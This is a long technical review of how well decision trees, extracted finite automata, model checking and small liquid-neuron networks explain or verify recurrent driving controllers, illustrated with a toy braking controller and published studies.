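Researchers usually measure a surrogate's fidelity as the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the network. This measure can be misleading when the important action is rare. Suppose a pedestrian is visible to the toy controller in one of every 1,000 frames. The controller brakes in that frame and the next three, so it brakes in four of every 1,000 frames.

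| Surrogate rule | Agreement over 1,000 frames | Braking frames matched |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if a pedestrian is visible | 99.7% | 1 of 4 |
| Never brake | 99.6% | 0 of 4 |
| Brake if a pedestrian was visible in any of the last four frames, counting this one | 100% | 4 of 4 |

The first rule is wrong about three of the four frames in which the car brakes, and it is hardly better than a rule that never brakes. A regulator told only that its fidelity was 99.7% might still accept it as a description of the car.

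Agreement is still a common measure. *ReShap* (November 2026) used it to score trees and linear models that imitated game-playing agents. In two of the games, one agent's recordings contained the same action throughout, so a surrogate that always chose that action would have matched them perfectly.

Reporting fidelity in more detail does not necessarily help. *ReasonX* (2026) reports it separately for each leaf of a tree, as the estimated chance that the network gives the same output as that leaf. The rule "brake if a pedestrian is visible" has two leaves. The "visible" leaf is always right, and the "not visible" leaf is right in 996 of 999 frames, so both look excellent. The fault shows up only when someone sorts the frames by what the network did, because the rule matches just 25% of the braking.

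VIPER's weights reveal the fault but cannot fix it. If each braking frame counts 100 times as much as an ordinary one, the rule's agreement falls to about 79%. But a tree that receives only the current frame cannot distinguish the three empty frames after a sighting from the other 996, so it must give the same output for all of them. Once a braking frame counts more than 332 times as much as an ordinary one, the best such tree brakes in every empty frame.

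Fidelity can also drop in unfamiliar conditions. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a small network on Californian house prices, leaving out the areas with the lowest and highest incomes, and fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate reproduced about 65% of the variation in the network's output within the training range, but only 29% in the low-income areas. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, similarly found that transformers with simplified internal representations matched the originals less well on new kinds of data. Neither experiment used a recurrent network, but the same problem could affect surrogates for driving networks, since crashes are likely to happen in unusual conditions.

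### Giving the surrogate a past

The four-frame rule in the table matches the toy controller perfectly because it takes recent history into account, but only for sightings that last a single frame. After a very long sighting, the controller brakes for ten empty frames and the rule for only three. A surrogate of a recurrent network therefore needs history as an input and examples of many different histories.

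This makes the surrogate much harder to read. Eleven frames of a single yes-or-no input can form 2,048 different histories, and in the toy controller, sightings from before those frames can occasionally change the decision. If a planner receives 19 numbers per frame about its own motion and the surrounding cars, three seconds at ten frames a second give it 570 inputs. A tree that branches on how fast the car behind was moving 1.7 seconds earlier may be accurate, but few people could follow it.

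Engineers could instead give the tree the hidden state as input. For the toy controller, a tree with one rule, "brake if the memory is at least 0.5", is a perfect surrogate. For a large network, the same approach produces questions about individual units, such as unit 212, which mean nothing to a passenger or a judge.

A third option is to give the tree a summary that people designed, such as the time since a pedestrian was last visible. *Stochastic Shortest Path with Energy Constraints in POMDPs* (2016) does something similar for simulated robots, using trees that choose actions from a running estimate of the probability of each possible state of the world. A designed summary makes the tree's questions readable, but a trained network may remember something quite different from what the designers put in it. *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees*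 (2024) points out that a tree can exactly represent any policy that depends only on the current state, and extends trees to policies with limited memory. Finite automata, which the next section covers, build the memory into the surrogate.

### Surrogates built for cars and boats

In a 2024 review, Kuznietsov and colleagues list ten surrogate methods for automated driving, four of which had a user study. The list does not record how closely any of the ten matched the system it imitated, so it is better evidence that people like such explanations than that the explanations are true.

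One of the ten, by Mishra and colleagues, used a decision tree to explain the choices of a simulated route-planning agent. In tests with students and experts, it worked better than text explanations. Omeiza and colleagues derived trees from descriptions of road scenes and turned the trees into sentences about an automated car's actions. They ran an extensive user study of how well people understood the car and how accountable they felt it was. However, Kuznietsov and colleagues found the method hard to assess for scenes it had not been designed for.

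Two projects on boats directly measured how closely a surrogate matched its network. In *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022) used a tree with a linear formula at each leaf to imitate a feed-forward network that docks a simulated ship. Over 1,000 dockings, the tree's commands for thrust and thruster angle differed from the network's by an average of 7.6% to 9.3% of the available range. When the tree steered the ship itself, it hit an obstacle about 3% more often than the network did. The tree has 681 leaves, so a person can trace a single decision but can't work through the whole tree. They report no user study.

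The surrogate tree differed most from the network in the dockings where the network failed, which are the kind of cases a crash investigator would care about. Gjærum and colleagues suggest that the tree may have had too few examples of such situations, or that the network had no proper strategy for them.

Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2023), in *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, worked with uncrewed surface vessels whose control software is deterministic and not a neural network. Their surrogate, a decision tree, used five facts about the mission, such as whether the vessel had found an obstacle, to predict which of six behaviours was active. It was right about 90% of the time in simulation and 99% of the time in a trial with two real vessels on the Charles River in Boston. However, the trial left out holding position, one of the behaviours the tree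 had confused with others. They did only an informal evaluation with users.

Gavriilidis and colleagues attribute the tree's errors in simulation to an internal state of the software that the tree did not receive. Their figures support this, because a small neural network trained on the same five facts was no more accurate than the tree, and a more complex surrogate cannot make up for the missing state.

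### Does a surrogate explain or rationalise?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should not rely on surrogates for important decisions. If a surrogate matched the original model everywhere, the original would be unnecessary. If it matches 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and users can't know which.

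The last step is too strong for a car with a recorder, because an engineer can compare the network's output with the surrogate's for each recorded decision. At frame 4, the toy controller brakes and the rule "brake if a pedestrian is visible" does not, so the rule can't explain this braking.

Rudin's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that a surrogate can give the right output while relying on different inputs. Suppose, in her example, that software uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether an offender will be arrested again. Because race is correlated with both inputs, a surrogate could accurately predict the software's outputs from race, but its explanation, "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", would be false. Similarly, a car may slow down at roadworks because the lane narrows, while its surrogate tree relies on traffic cones.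 The two agree at every site where cones and narrowing occur together, so a fidelity score computed on recordings of those sites cannot reveal the mistake. Rudin would call such a surrogate a summary of the model's predictions rather than an explanation.

A developer could also exploit the gap deliberately. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a developer can build a biased model whose bias these two methods fail to reveal. One reason, according to Gjærum and colleagues, is that the methods rely on altered inputs that are often unrealistic. No ordinary road scene is full of grey patches, so a company could in principle train a network to recognise such images and behave well on them. An outside assessor should therefore also test the network on realistic changes, such as a scene re-recorded without the cones.

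Experts do not reliably notice a misleading surrogate. *How do I fool you?* (2019) reports a study in which 41 domain experts saw either a model's internals or one of three surrogates for it. Those who saw the internals distrusted the model because it used race and gender, but two of the surrogates led people to trust it.

### Surrogates as a source of suspicions

An engineer looking for faults can safely use a surrogate that is sometimes wrong, because the engineer can test its suggestions on the network. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier that labelled an animal a wolf if there was snow in the picture and a husky otherwise. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, first without and then with LIME's explanations. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as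 a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The change is large, though some of the students might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway.

*ORCAID* (2026) automatically identifies possible weaknesses in a trained controller and tests for them. It extracts rules from the controller, mirrors them, and forces the controller to follow the mirrored versions. If the controller then does better, it had a weakness in the mirrored situation. For a car, this could reveal that the network gives enough room to cyclists on the right but not on the left.

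A surrogate used to justify driving decisions should come with measurements of how often it matches the network for each action, including rare ones, and a record of the conditions in which this was checked. If a rule such as "slows for cones" is wrong, an engineer may lose a few hours of work, but a court that accepted it as the car's reason might blame the wrong party.

### Letting the tree drive

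Rudin's remedy is to use a readable model from the start. If a tree drives the car, it doesn't have to match a network, and the path through its questions to an action is the real reason for the decision. Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried this with simulated cars in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*. They trained trees directly by trial and error, with a short formula at each leaf, and compared them with large feed-forward networks and with trees distilled from those networks. The table gives average scores for four tasks. Higher is better, and scores are comparable only within a row.

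| Task | Distilled tree | Distilled tree with DAgger | Directly trained tree, two inputs per formula | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | -359.0 | 395.2 | 458.5 | 478.2 |
| Single-lane ring | 123.2 | 121.5 | 121.9 | 121.7 |
| Multi-lane ring | 503.2 | 1249.4 | 1280.4 | 1011.9 |
| Figure-eight track | 831.1 | 1113.8 | 1088.6 | 1104.3 |

The directly trained tree scored about 4% lower than the network in lane keeping and 1% lower on the figure-eight track. It outscored the network on the multi-lane ring, but this lead is less impressive because a smaller network scored 1239.5 there. A tree that had only copied the network's own drives drove badly in lane keeping.

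Paleja and colleagues then simulated a stretch of the I-94 motorway in Michigan. Over ten test drives, a tree with four leaves got the highest score of any model and attempted no unsafe lane changes. Another four-leaf tree, with one input per formula, attempted 30, so a readable tree was not necessarily safe. In a separate test, 34 people worked out a model's output by hand more accurately and much faster from a tree than from a network. Engineers can also quickly check a tree for properties such as never accelerating hard when a person is within five metres.

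These trees were small, but *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that VIPER's trees can grow too deep for people to work through themselves. The I-94 tree also received 19 ready-made numbers, such as the distance and speed of the car ahead. Rudin's claim that readable models need not be less accurate is most convincing for inputs of this kind. A tree that tested single pixels could hardly recognise a cyclist, so a car driven by a tree would still need a neural network for perception.

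In the motorway case with the phantom vehicle, the tree's record would prove that the planner braked because its input listed a stopped vehicle 40 metres ahead. The investigator would then have to find out why the perception system reported that vehicle. If the perception network is recurrent, as Tesla's video module was in 2021, the cause may again be in a hidden state.

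## Can explicit rules be extracted from a recurrent network and checked?

Unlike a decision tree, a finite automaton has memory. It is always in one of a fixed number of states, each with an action, and a table gives the next state for every combination of state and input. A person can follow the table by hand, and a computer can check every route through it. Researchers who extract rules from recurrent networks hope that a hidden state made of hundreds of numbers works much like a short list of states.

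When a pedestrian is visible in a single frame, the toy controller brakes in that frame and the next three. A five-state automaton does the same by counting the frames since the last sighting.

| State | Action | Next state if a pedestrian is visible | Next state if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sighting now | Brake | Sighting now | One frame ago |
| One frame ago | Brake | Sighting now | Two frames ago |
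| Two frames ago | Brake | Sighting now | Three frames ago |
| Three frames ago | Brake | Sighting now | Clear |
| Clear | Don't brake | Sighting now | Clear |

A passenger or a judge could understand the rule that the car brakes after a sighting until the fourth consecutive empty frame. Whether this rule accurately describes the network depends partly on how the engineers obtained it.

### Grouping hidden states into clusters

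In the older method, engineers run the network on many sequences, record its memory (the hidden state) at every step, and cluster the recorded states into K groups with similar values. Each group becomes a state of the automaton. For each group and each input, the engineers find the group the network moved to most often and use that move as the automaton's transition. A standard algorithm then merges any states that behave identically.

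The result depends heavily on K. Suppose the recordings of the toy controller contain only widely spaced sightings. The memory is then close to 1, 0.8, 0.64 or 0.512 while the car brakes, and below 0.5 otherwise. Five clusters give the five-state automaton, but four entries in its "visible" column are guesses because the recordings never include a second sighting while the car is still braking. With only two clusters, one for braking and one for not braking, an empty frame keeps the memory in the braking cluster in three cases out of four. The engineers would keep that move and discard the other, so their automaton would brake forever after one sighting.

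Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured how often clustering works. They used the Tomita languages, a standard set of seven simple rules for strings of 0s and 1s, such as "no three 0s in a row". Each rule has a known automaton with only a few states, so researchers can tell whether they have extracted the right one. For each language, Wang and colleagues trained ten networks and tried 13 values of K on each. On average, 75% of attempts produced a fully accurate automaton, with rates from 50% to 100% depending on the language. Many of the failures came from setting K too low. The networks were second-order, a type that suits automata well, so an LSTM might do worse.

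Some of the extracted automata were more accurate than the networks they came from. For the rule about three 0s, networks that made no mistakes on strings of up to 15 symbols got nearly all strings of 200 symbols wrong, while the automata extracted from them got these right. Such an automaton is useful to someone who wants the correct rule, but it is a problem for a crash investigator because it describes what the network should have learned and leaves out the network's mistakes.

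### Learning from queries and counterexamples

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2018), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav avoid choosing K in advance by using L*, an algorithm Angluin published in 1987 that learns an automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query runs the network on one sequence and records the output. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton matches the network on every sequence and, if it doesn't, returns a counterexample, a sequence on which they differ.

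L* records the network's outputs in a table whose rows are histories and whose columns are possible continuations. If two histories lead to the same output after every continuation tried so far, they share a state. When the table is complete, the algorithm proposes an automaton. If a counterexample is found, the algorithm adds a continuation that separates histories wrongly assigned to the same state.

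The five-state automaton is correct for any single sighting, but it fails when a pedestrian is visible in two consecutive frames, numbered 0 and 1 here.

| Frame | Pedestrian visible | Network's memory | Network brakes | Automaton brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | 1 | yes | yes |
| 1 | yes | 1.8 | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | 1.44 | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | 1.152 | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | 0.922 | yes | yes |
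| 5 | no | 0.737 | yes | no |
| 6 | no | 0.590 | yes | no |
| 7 | no | 0.472 | no | no |

The network brakes through frame 6, while the automaton stops braking after frame 4. The automaton is in the same state, "sighting now", after one sighting and after two, but four empty frames later the network has stopped braking in only one of the two cases. The automaton therefore needs a different state for each history.

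The "clear" state has to split as well. Four frames after a single sighting, the car is no longer braking, but its memory is still 0.41. If a pedestrian appears in the next frame, the memory rises to 1.33 and the car brakes for four more empty frames. It would brake for only three if its memory had started at zero.

For the toy controller, this splitting never ends. The car brakes now if its memory is at least 0.5, and it will brake after one empty frame if its memory is now at least 0.625. Every possible future sequence has such a cut-off, c. Adding an empty frame to the start of the sequence changes the cut-off to 1.25c, and adding a sighting changes it to 1.25(c - 1). As fractions, the first two cut-offs are 1/2 and 5/8, and the denominator quadruples with each added frame, so longer sequences always produce new cut-offs. Infinitely many of these lie between 0 and 5, the range of the memory,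 because adding an empty frame when the cut-off is below 4 and a sighting otherwise keeps it in that range. The memory can get arbitrarily close to any value in the range, and an automaton needs different states for histories on opposite sides of a cut-off. Therefore, no finite automaton matches this one-number network on sequences of every length, if the network stores its memory exactly.

### Where extraction from strings breaks down

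Weiss and colleagues could not answer equivalence queries exactly, so they approximated the answers. They compare each proposed automaton with a second, rougher one, built by dividing the network's hidden states into groups, starting with a single group. When the two automata classify a sequence differently, they check the sequence against the network. Either the proposed automaton was wrong and L* receives the sequence as a counterexample, or the grouping was too coarse and one group is split. Every counterexample is therefore genuine, but when the two automata agree, both may still be wrong about the network.

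This method recovered the correct automaton for all seven Tomita languages in under two seconds each. Weiss and colleagues then trained 54 LSTMs and GRUs on randomly generated languages. In 36 cases, the extraction finished with exactly the automaton that defined the language. In one case, it stopped with a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

The method failed to extract an accurate automaton from an LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses. The network had classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the method found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. After about three minutes, L* produced an automaton with 134 states whose accuracy on the training strings was close to random, and the next refinement ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network had learned something too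 complicated for a small automaton to represent.

The failed extraction was still useful to an engineer, because it exposed a fault that 42,000 examples had not revealed. Similarly, a counterexample from a driving network might be a short history after which the car brakes for no good reason. The engineer can replay that history, and it remains valid evidence even if nobody extracts a complete automaton.

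State merging extracts an automaton without equivalence queries or a value of K. In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) start with a tree that has a separate state for every prefix of the recorded sequences. They merge two states if the network gives the same output in both and its hidden states point in nearly the same direction. The resulting automata matched simple recurrent networks on all seven Tomita languages. They warn that the method may give only a finite approximation of an LSTM. An LSTM can learn to count, but an automaton with a fixed number of states can count only up to a limit.

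### Extraction from networks that act

A driving network chooses actions from input much richer than a string of symbols. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) extracted automata from networks that play Atari video games from the screen image. These automata are Moore machines, in which each state determines an action, as in the five-state table.

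Koul and colleagues start with a trained game-playing network and train two small additional networks, one for its hidden state and one for the image features. Each compresses its input into a short code whose entries are all -1, 0 or 1, then reconstructs the input from that code. They insert both into the original network, so that its hidden state and the image features have to pass through a code. If the network then plays worse, they train it further to imitate the original. Finally, they record which codes occur, turn them into states and observations, and merge the equivalent ones.

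The machines were surprisingly small. The one that played Pong, a table-tennis game, perfectly needed three states and ten kinds of observation. The machine for Bowling had only one kind of observation, which means that the network played a fixed sequence of moves regardless of what was on the screen, and people watching it play would not easily have noticed this.

In Breakout, where the player clears a wall of bricks, the original network scored 773 and the best extracted machine scored 423. The machine did not press the fire button, which the player has to do to continue after clearing the first wall. Koul and colleagues attribute this failure to poor reconstruction of rare situations.

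Because the codes are part of the network, engineers could let the modified network drive, as they could with a decision tree. They would still have to show that it drives well, and its table of moves would cover only situations that occurred during the recordings.

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that the smallest machine can be misleading. Merging equivalent states preserves what the machine does, but it puts frames that look quite different to a person into the same state. They therefore kept the large machine and simplified only its diagram, for example by replacing a long unbranched run of states with a single arrow.

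One of Danesh and colleagues' Pong machines had 383 states and never branched, so the recorded play was a fixed sequence of moves that did not depend on the screen. Merging its states left three states and 12 kinds of observation. Koul and colleagues had interpreted a machine of that form as a player that reacts to the screen and needs no memory. Both machines score a perfect 21. This version of the game is deterministic, so the same moves always produce the same screens, and either the screen or the position in the sequence is enough to determine the next move. Traffic is not deterministic, so a fixed sequence of moves would soon fail. Danesh and colleagues report that their approach reaches its limits as tasks become more random. In a simulated moon landing, their machine had 1,426 states and 195 branching points, of which they could remove only 11.

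### Checking the extracted rules

Once engineers have an automaton, they can use model checking, which examines everything the automaton can do in a mathematical model of its surroundings. In *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020) combined model checking with the method of Koul and colleagues. They stated the requirements in temporal logic, a notation for rules about order in time, such as "avoid every obstacle until reaching the target". Their model of the surroundings has a finite number of situations and known probabilities of moving between them, and the controller observes only part of each situation.

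The model and the extracted controller together form a system of linear equations, and solving it gives the exact probability of meeting the requirement. If that probability is too low, the model checker identifies the critical situations, and Carr and colleagues measure how random the controller's choices are in them. If the choices are close to random, they take this as a sign that the network has had too little training and retrain it on those situations. If the choices are not close to random, they extract a controller with more states.

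Their largest task was a grid with fixed and moving obstacles and 160,000 possible situations. A controller with nine memory states had a 0.98 probability of reaching the target without hitting anything, and the procedure took over two hours. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach by training one network for a set of models and checking the extracted controller against the worst of them. On problems with many possible situations, these controllers outperformed those from leading solvers.

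The guarantee covers the extracted controller and may be false for the original network. A model checker could prove two rules about the five-state automaton:

- After a sighting, the car brakes for at least three more frames.
- The car never brakes more than three frames after the last sighting.

The toy controller also obeys the first rule, because a sighting always raises its memory to at least 1. But it breaks the second rule, because it brakes for five empty frames after two consecutive sightings. The second proof is valid for the extracted controller, but a regulator who took it as evidence about the network would believe something false about the car. Anyone who relies on such a proof should either let the extracted controller drive or prove separately that the network agrees with it.

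The guarantee also depends on the model. Engineers can write down every situation on a grid, but a comparable model for a car would need probabilities for how pedestrians step off kerbs and how other drivers respond. Hudák and colleagues note that exact models are rarely available. Their method partly deals with this by using a set of models, but the real street may not behave like any of them.

None of these studies extracted an automaton from a driving network. Carr and colleagues mention autonomous vehicles as systems that need guarantees, but their controllers move through mazes and grids. The other control experiments used games and standard problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart.

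### Do the states belong to the network or to the observer?

Wang and colleagues discuss an objection from Kolen's 1994 paper *Fool's Gold*. A recurrent network's memory varies continuously, and tiny differences in it can grow until they change the output. If an observer treats two slightly different memories as one state, the same input may later lead from that state to different states. The extracted machine then appears to behave randomly, although the network is deterministic. The apparent randomness results from how finely the observer measured the memory, and the states themselves may too.

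The two-cluster version of the toy controller has this fault. When it is in the braking state, an empty frame sometimes keeps it there and sometimes moves it out. This looks random only because of how the engineers grouped the memory values.

Wang and colleagues replied with experiments that started networks from random memory values. With a large enough K, these starting values hardly affected the extracted automata. This is reassuring for the Tomita languages, where a small correct automaton exists and a well-trained network tends to keep its memories in separate groups. The result does not answer Kolen's objection in cases where no such automaton exists, as with the toy controller, or where nobody knows what the correct one would be, as with a car.

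Even when a correct automaton exists, the network may not use its states. Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, trained networks on about 500 languages and tried to identify the state of the smallest correct automaton from the network's hidden state. Their accuracy was not very high, and it fell as the automata grew. It improved when they merged a few of the automaton's states into superstates, which suggests that the networks had not kept some of the distinctions in the formal rule. A driving network might similarly treat "pedestrian waiting at the kerb" and "pedestrian about to cross" as one situation. An automaton with separate states for the two would then contain a distinction that the network doesn't make.

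### Limits on proving that an automaton matches

Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a recurrent network and a finite automaton are equivalent. Their proof concerns networks that assign a probability to each string, with a single hidden layer of ReLU units and weights of unlimited precision. Such a network can run any computer program by storing the program's data in the digits of its hidden state. For any program, Marzouk and de la Higuera construct a network that is equivalent to a trivial one-state automaton if and only if the program never stops. An algorithm that could always decide equivalence would therefore determine whether any program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

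They leave open whether the same holds for networks with smoother functions such as tanh. The question becomes answerable when limited to strings up to a fixed length, but the time needed can grow exponentially. It is NP-hard to decide whether a network whose probabilities are guaranteed to add up to 1 ever differs from an automaton by more than a given amount on strings up to a fixed length. They argue that this also holds for LSTMs and GRUs, and for networks that store each number in only two bits.

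A car's computer has finite precision, so the impossibility proof does not apply to it. A network on that computer is technically already a finite automaton, because its memory can take only a limited number of values. If the toy controller stored its memory in 16 bits, it would have at most 65,536 states, which a computer could list almost instantly. A network with 64 units of 16 bits each can have 2^1024 states, or about 10^308, which is too many for any computer to list. Most of these probably never occur on the road. The Atari networks had 32 memory units, yet the machines extracted from them typically had between a few hundred and a few thousand states before merging. But these are only the states that occurred in recordings, and an unusual crash could involve one that did not.

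### From symbols to camera images

The methods work best when there are few possible inputs. The Tomita languages have two symbols, and the email addresses used 38 characters. Wei, Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages*, worked with LSTMs that classify text. Their automata attach weights to the moves between states to represent probabilities as well as yes-or-no outputs. Wei, Zhang and Sun estimate that about half of the 20,317 different words in a set of news titles occur no more than twice, so the recordings contain no move for most combinations of state and word.

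The automaton agreed with the network on only 26% of the news titles when Wei and colleagues left the missing moves blank. Agreement rose to 84% after they filled the gaps with moves from similar states and added artificial sentences, and it reached 94% on a second task, recognising abusive comments. These results are respectable, but many of the automaton's moves are informed guesses.

The problem is far worse for camera images. Even a greyscale picture of 80 by 80 pixels, the size Koul and colleagues used, can take 256^6400 different values if each pixel has 256 shades. Almost every frame is new, so a table with one column per image is useless. Koul and colleagues compress the images into codes, but the codes have no descriptive names. A computer can check an explicit rule such as "in state 2, after observation 7, brake", but a judge would learn nothing from it without knowing which road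 scenes count as observation 7.

Engineers could choose the symbols, such as "pedestrian visible" and "no pedestrian visible". This would make the automaton readable, but L* is hard to apply to a network that receives images, because each membership query requires turning a string of symbols into a video, and many videos fit the same string. The network might brake for a pedestrian in a dark coat and not for one in a light coat. The same query would then have two answers, and Weiss and colleagues note that L* does not tolerate noise. Extraction is more promising for a planner that receives a short list of objects from a separate perception system, although, as with a tree, perception would remain unexplained.

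### Proving something about the network itself

Engineers can also try to prove a rule directly about the network, without extracting anything. This is easy for the toy controller. Its memory starts below 5, and if it is below 5 at one step, it is below 0.8 × 5 + 1 = 5 at the next, so it never reaches 5. After 11 empty frames, it is below 5 × 0.8^11, or about 0.43, and the car is not braking. This proves for every history, however long, that the car never brakes for more than ten frames after the last sighting, although no finite automaton can reproduce the controller exactly.

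The proof relies on a limit that holds at every step, and such limits are much harder to find for a large network with gates. Another method copies the network once for each time step and gives the copies to a solver, a program that searches for an input that breaks the rule. If the solver proves that there is none, the rule holds for every allowed input sequence of that length. For a planner that receives a list of objects, the rule might require at least half of maximum braking whenever a pedestrian has been within ten metres for the last five frames. For a network that receives camera images, nobody can specify in terms of pixels which images show a pedestrian within ten metres, so the solver has no exact rule to check.

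Carr and colleagues noted in 2020 that the effort such solvers need grows exponentially with the number of variables, and that the existing methods relied on ReLU units, whereas an ordinary LSTM uses smooth functions. Each ReLU unit is either on or off at each step, so 64 units over 30 frames, or three seconds of driving at ten frames a second, give up to 2^1920 combinations. Solvers can rule out many of these together, so the number alone does not determine whether a proof is feasible. But doubling either the units or the frames squares the number of combinations, which is one reason to build driving networks with far fewer units. More recent work still avoids checking the network directly. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the task as hard in general and recommends extracting a controller first, as Hudák and colleagues do.

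## Is a recurrent network of 19 neurons transparent?

Some researchers have tried to make a recurrent network so small that people can inspect every neuron, instead of imitating the network with a tree or extracting an automaton from it. *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) presents the best-known result, the neural circuit policy (NCP), which keeps a car in its lane with 19 recurrent neurons. In IST Austria's press release about the project, *New Deep Learning Models* (2020), Hasani said people can identify the role of "every single cell" in any driving decision. If so, an investigator could explain a swerve by examining the network itself.

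The design borrows from C. elegans, a worm with about 300 neurons. In *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed to Learn Simple Robotic Control?*, Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2018) reused a biological circuit for simulated and real control tasks. Lechner (2018) claimed in *Neuronal Circuit Policies* that people could interpret such circuits cell by cell. The 2020 network added layers that process camera images.

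### Neurons that forget at a variable speed

NCPs consist of liquid time-constant neurons. The name refers to the speed at which they respond and forget, which changes with their input. Their state follows the equation

dx/dt = -[1/τ + f(x, I)] x + f(x, I) A

Here x is the hidden state, with one number per neuron, and dx/dt is the rate at which it changes. I is the input from the image-processing layers. The time constant τ sets how quickly a neuron's state decays when it receives no signal. The function f, which the network learns in training, gives the strength of the incoming signal, and A is the value towards which that signal moves the neuron's state. The first term makes the old state decay, and the second adds new information. Because f appears in both terms, a strong signal also speeds up the decay.

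Suppose one neuron has τ = 1 second and A = 1, and f is 9 per second while a pedestrian is visible and 0 otherwise. The neuron approaches 0.9 with a time constant of 0.1 seconds during the sighting, then fades with a time constant of 1 second. If the car brakes whenever the neuron is at 0.5 or more, it keeps braking for about 0.6 seconds after a long sighting. The toy controller's memory always fades at the same rate, but this neuron responds to a sighting ten times faster than it fades afterwards.

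A car's computer has to calculate in steps. Hasani (2020), in *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments*, the dissertation on which the journal paper draws, gives an update for each neuron i, which amounts to

new x_i = [ (C_i/Δ) x_i + g_i r_i + Σ_j s_ij E_ij ] / [ C_i/Δ + g_i + Σ_j s_ij ]

This is a weighted average of the neuron's old value x_i, its resting value r_i and a target value E_ij for each incoming connection, or synapse. The old value has weight C_i/Δ, where Δ is the length of the step, and the resting value has weight g_i. Each synapse has weight s_ij, which depends on the state of the sending neuron j. If the weights are 6 for the old value, 1 for the resting value and 3 for a single synapse, the new value is 60% old value, 10% resting value and 30% the synapse's target value.

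An average always lies within the range of the values it combines, so each neuron's state stays within fixed limits. Hasani's team had to clip the memories of the LSTM and another comparison network to stop them from growing indefinitely.

These shares are exact, but only for one step. The system takes six steps per camera frame, at 30 frames a second, and the synapse weights keep changing. Tracing one second of steering by hand would mean following 19 neurons through 180 updates each. The difficulty with LSTM gates also applies here, because an active synapse both adds new content and dilutes the old.

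### From the camera to the steering

The 19 neurons receive 32 numbers, or features, that five convolutional layers compute from each camera image. These features feed 12 interneurons, which feed 6 command neurons, which feed a single motor neuron. The motor neuron outputs the curvature of the path to follow, which other software converts into a steering angle.

A program wires the layers by drawing a fixed number of random connections for each neuron and making each connection excitatory or inhibitory with equal probability. The command neurons also connect to one another. The plan of the layers therefore comes from the worm, but the individual connections do not.

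The table compares the NCP with two other recurrent networks that Hasani's team tested. The CT-RNN is a continuous-time network whose neurons have fixed time constants.

| Network | Front-end parameters | Recurrent neurons | Synapses | Recurrent parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCP | 79,420 | 19 | 253 | 1,065 |
| CT-RNN | 79,420 | 64 | 6,112 | 6,273 |
| LSTM | 79,420 | 64 | 24,640 | 24,897 |

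The complete NCP system has 80,485 parameters, 98.7% of them in the front end. It is still small compared with a feed-forward network the team also tested, which has about 5.07 million parameters, 63 times as many. Some published comparisons exaggerate how sparse the NCP is. Yuan (2020), a news report, describes the NCP's control network as 970 times sparser than the LSTM and 241 times sparser than the CT-RNN, but the synapse counts give ratios of about 97 and 24.

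### Tests on recordings and on a track

The team first tested the networks on about five hours of recorded driving around Boston, which excluded lane changes, crossings and congestion. The NCP's average squared error was 3.22, compared with 3.17 for the LSTM and 4.28 for the feed-forward network. The errors varied so much between the ten test sets that these differences mean little. An LSTM with only 19 units scored 3.38, so an ordinary recurrent network can also be small without losing much accuracy. The layered wiring may have helped the liquid neurons, since a fully connected version had an error of 5.18.

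For the road test, the team trained the networks on 94 minutes of human driving on a private track. Each network then steered a Toyota Prius around the same track at a constant speed of about 16 kilometres an hour. Whenever the car left the road, someone steered it back and recorded a crash. Each network drove five laps with clean images and two laps at each of three levels of random pixel noise.

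Hasani reports that the NCP stayed on the road much better than the other networks as the noise increased, but shows the crash counts only in a chart. The LSTM had matched the recordings from the track better than the NCP, with an error of 3.70 compared with 5.09, so a good match with human driving did not guarantee good driving in noise. But the test used only two laps per noise level, and random static is unlike the glare or rain that normally affects a camera. The CT-RNN also stayed on the road in the two incidents that Hasani illustrates, while the LSTM and the feed-forward network crashed.

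Hasani's definition of interpretability includes robustness, along with trust, fairness and several other qualities. For an investigator, robustness is separate from interpretability, because a network could keep a car in its lane despite heavy input noise for reasons nobody understands.

### What the maps and neuron traces showed

The team produced saliency maps, which highlight regions of the camera image, to find out which parts of the road mattered to each network. The NCP's maps highlighted the road near the horizon, while the LSTM's and the feed-forward network's mostly highlighted the roadside. The NCP's maps also changed least when the team added noise.

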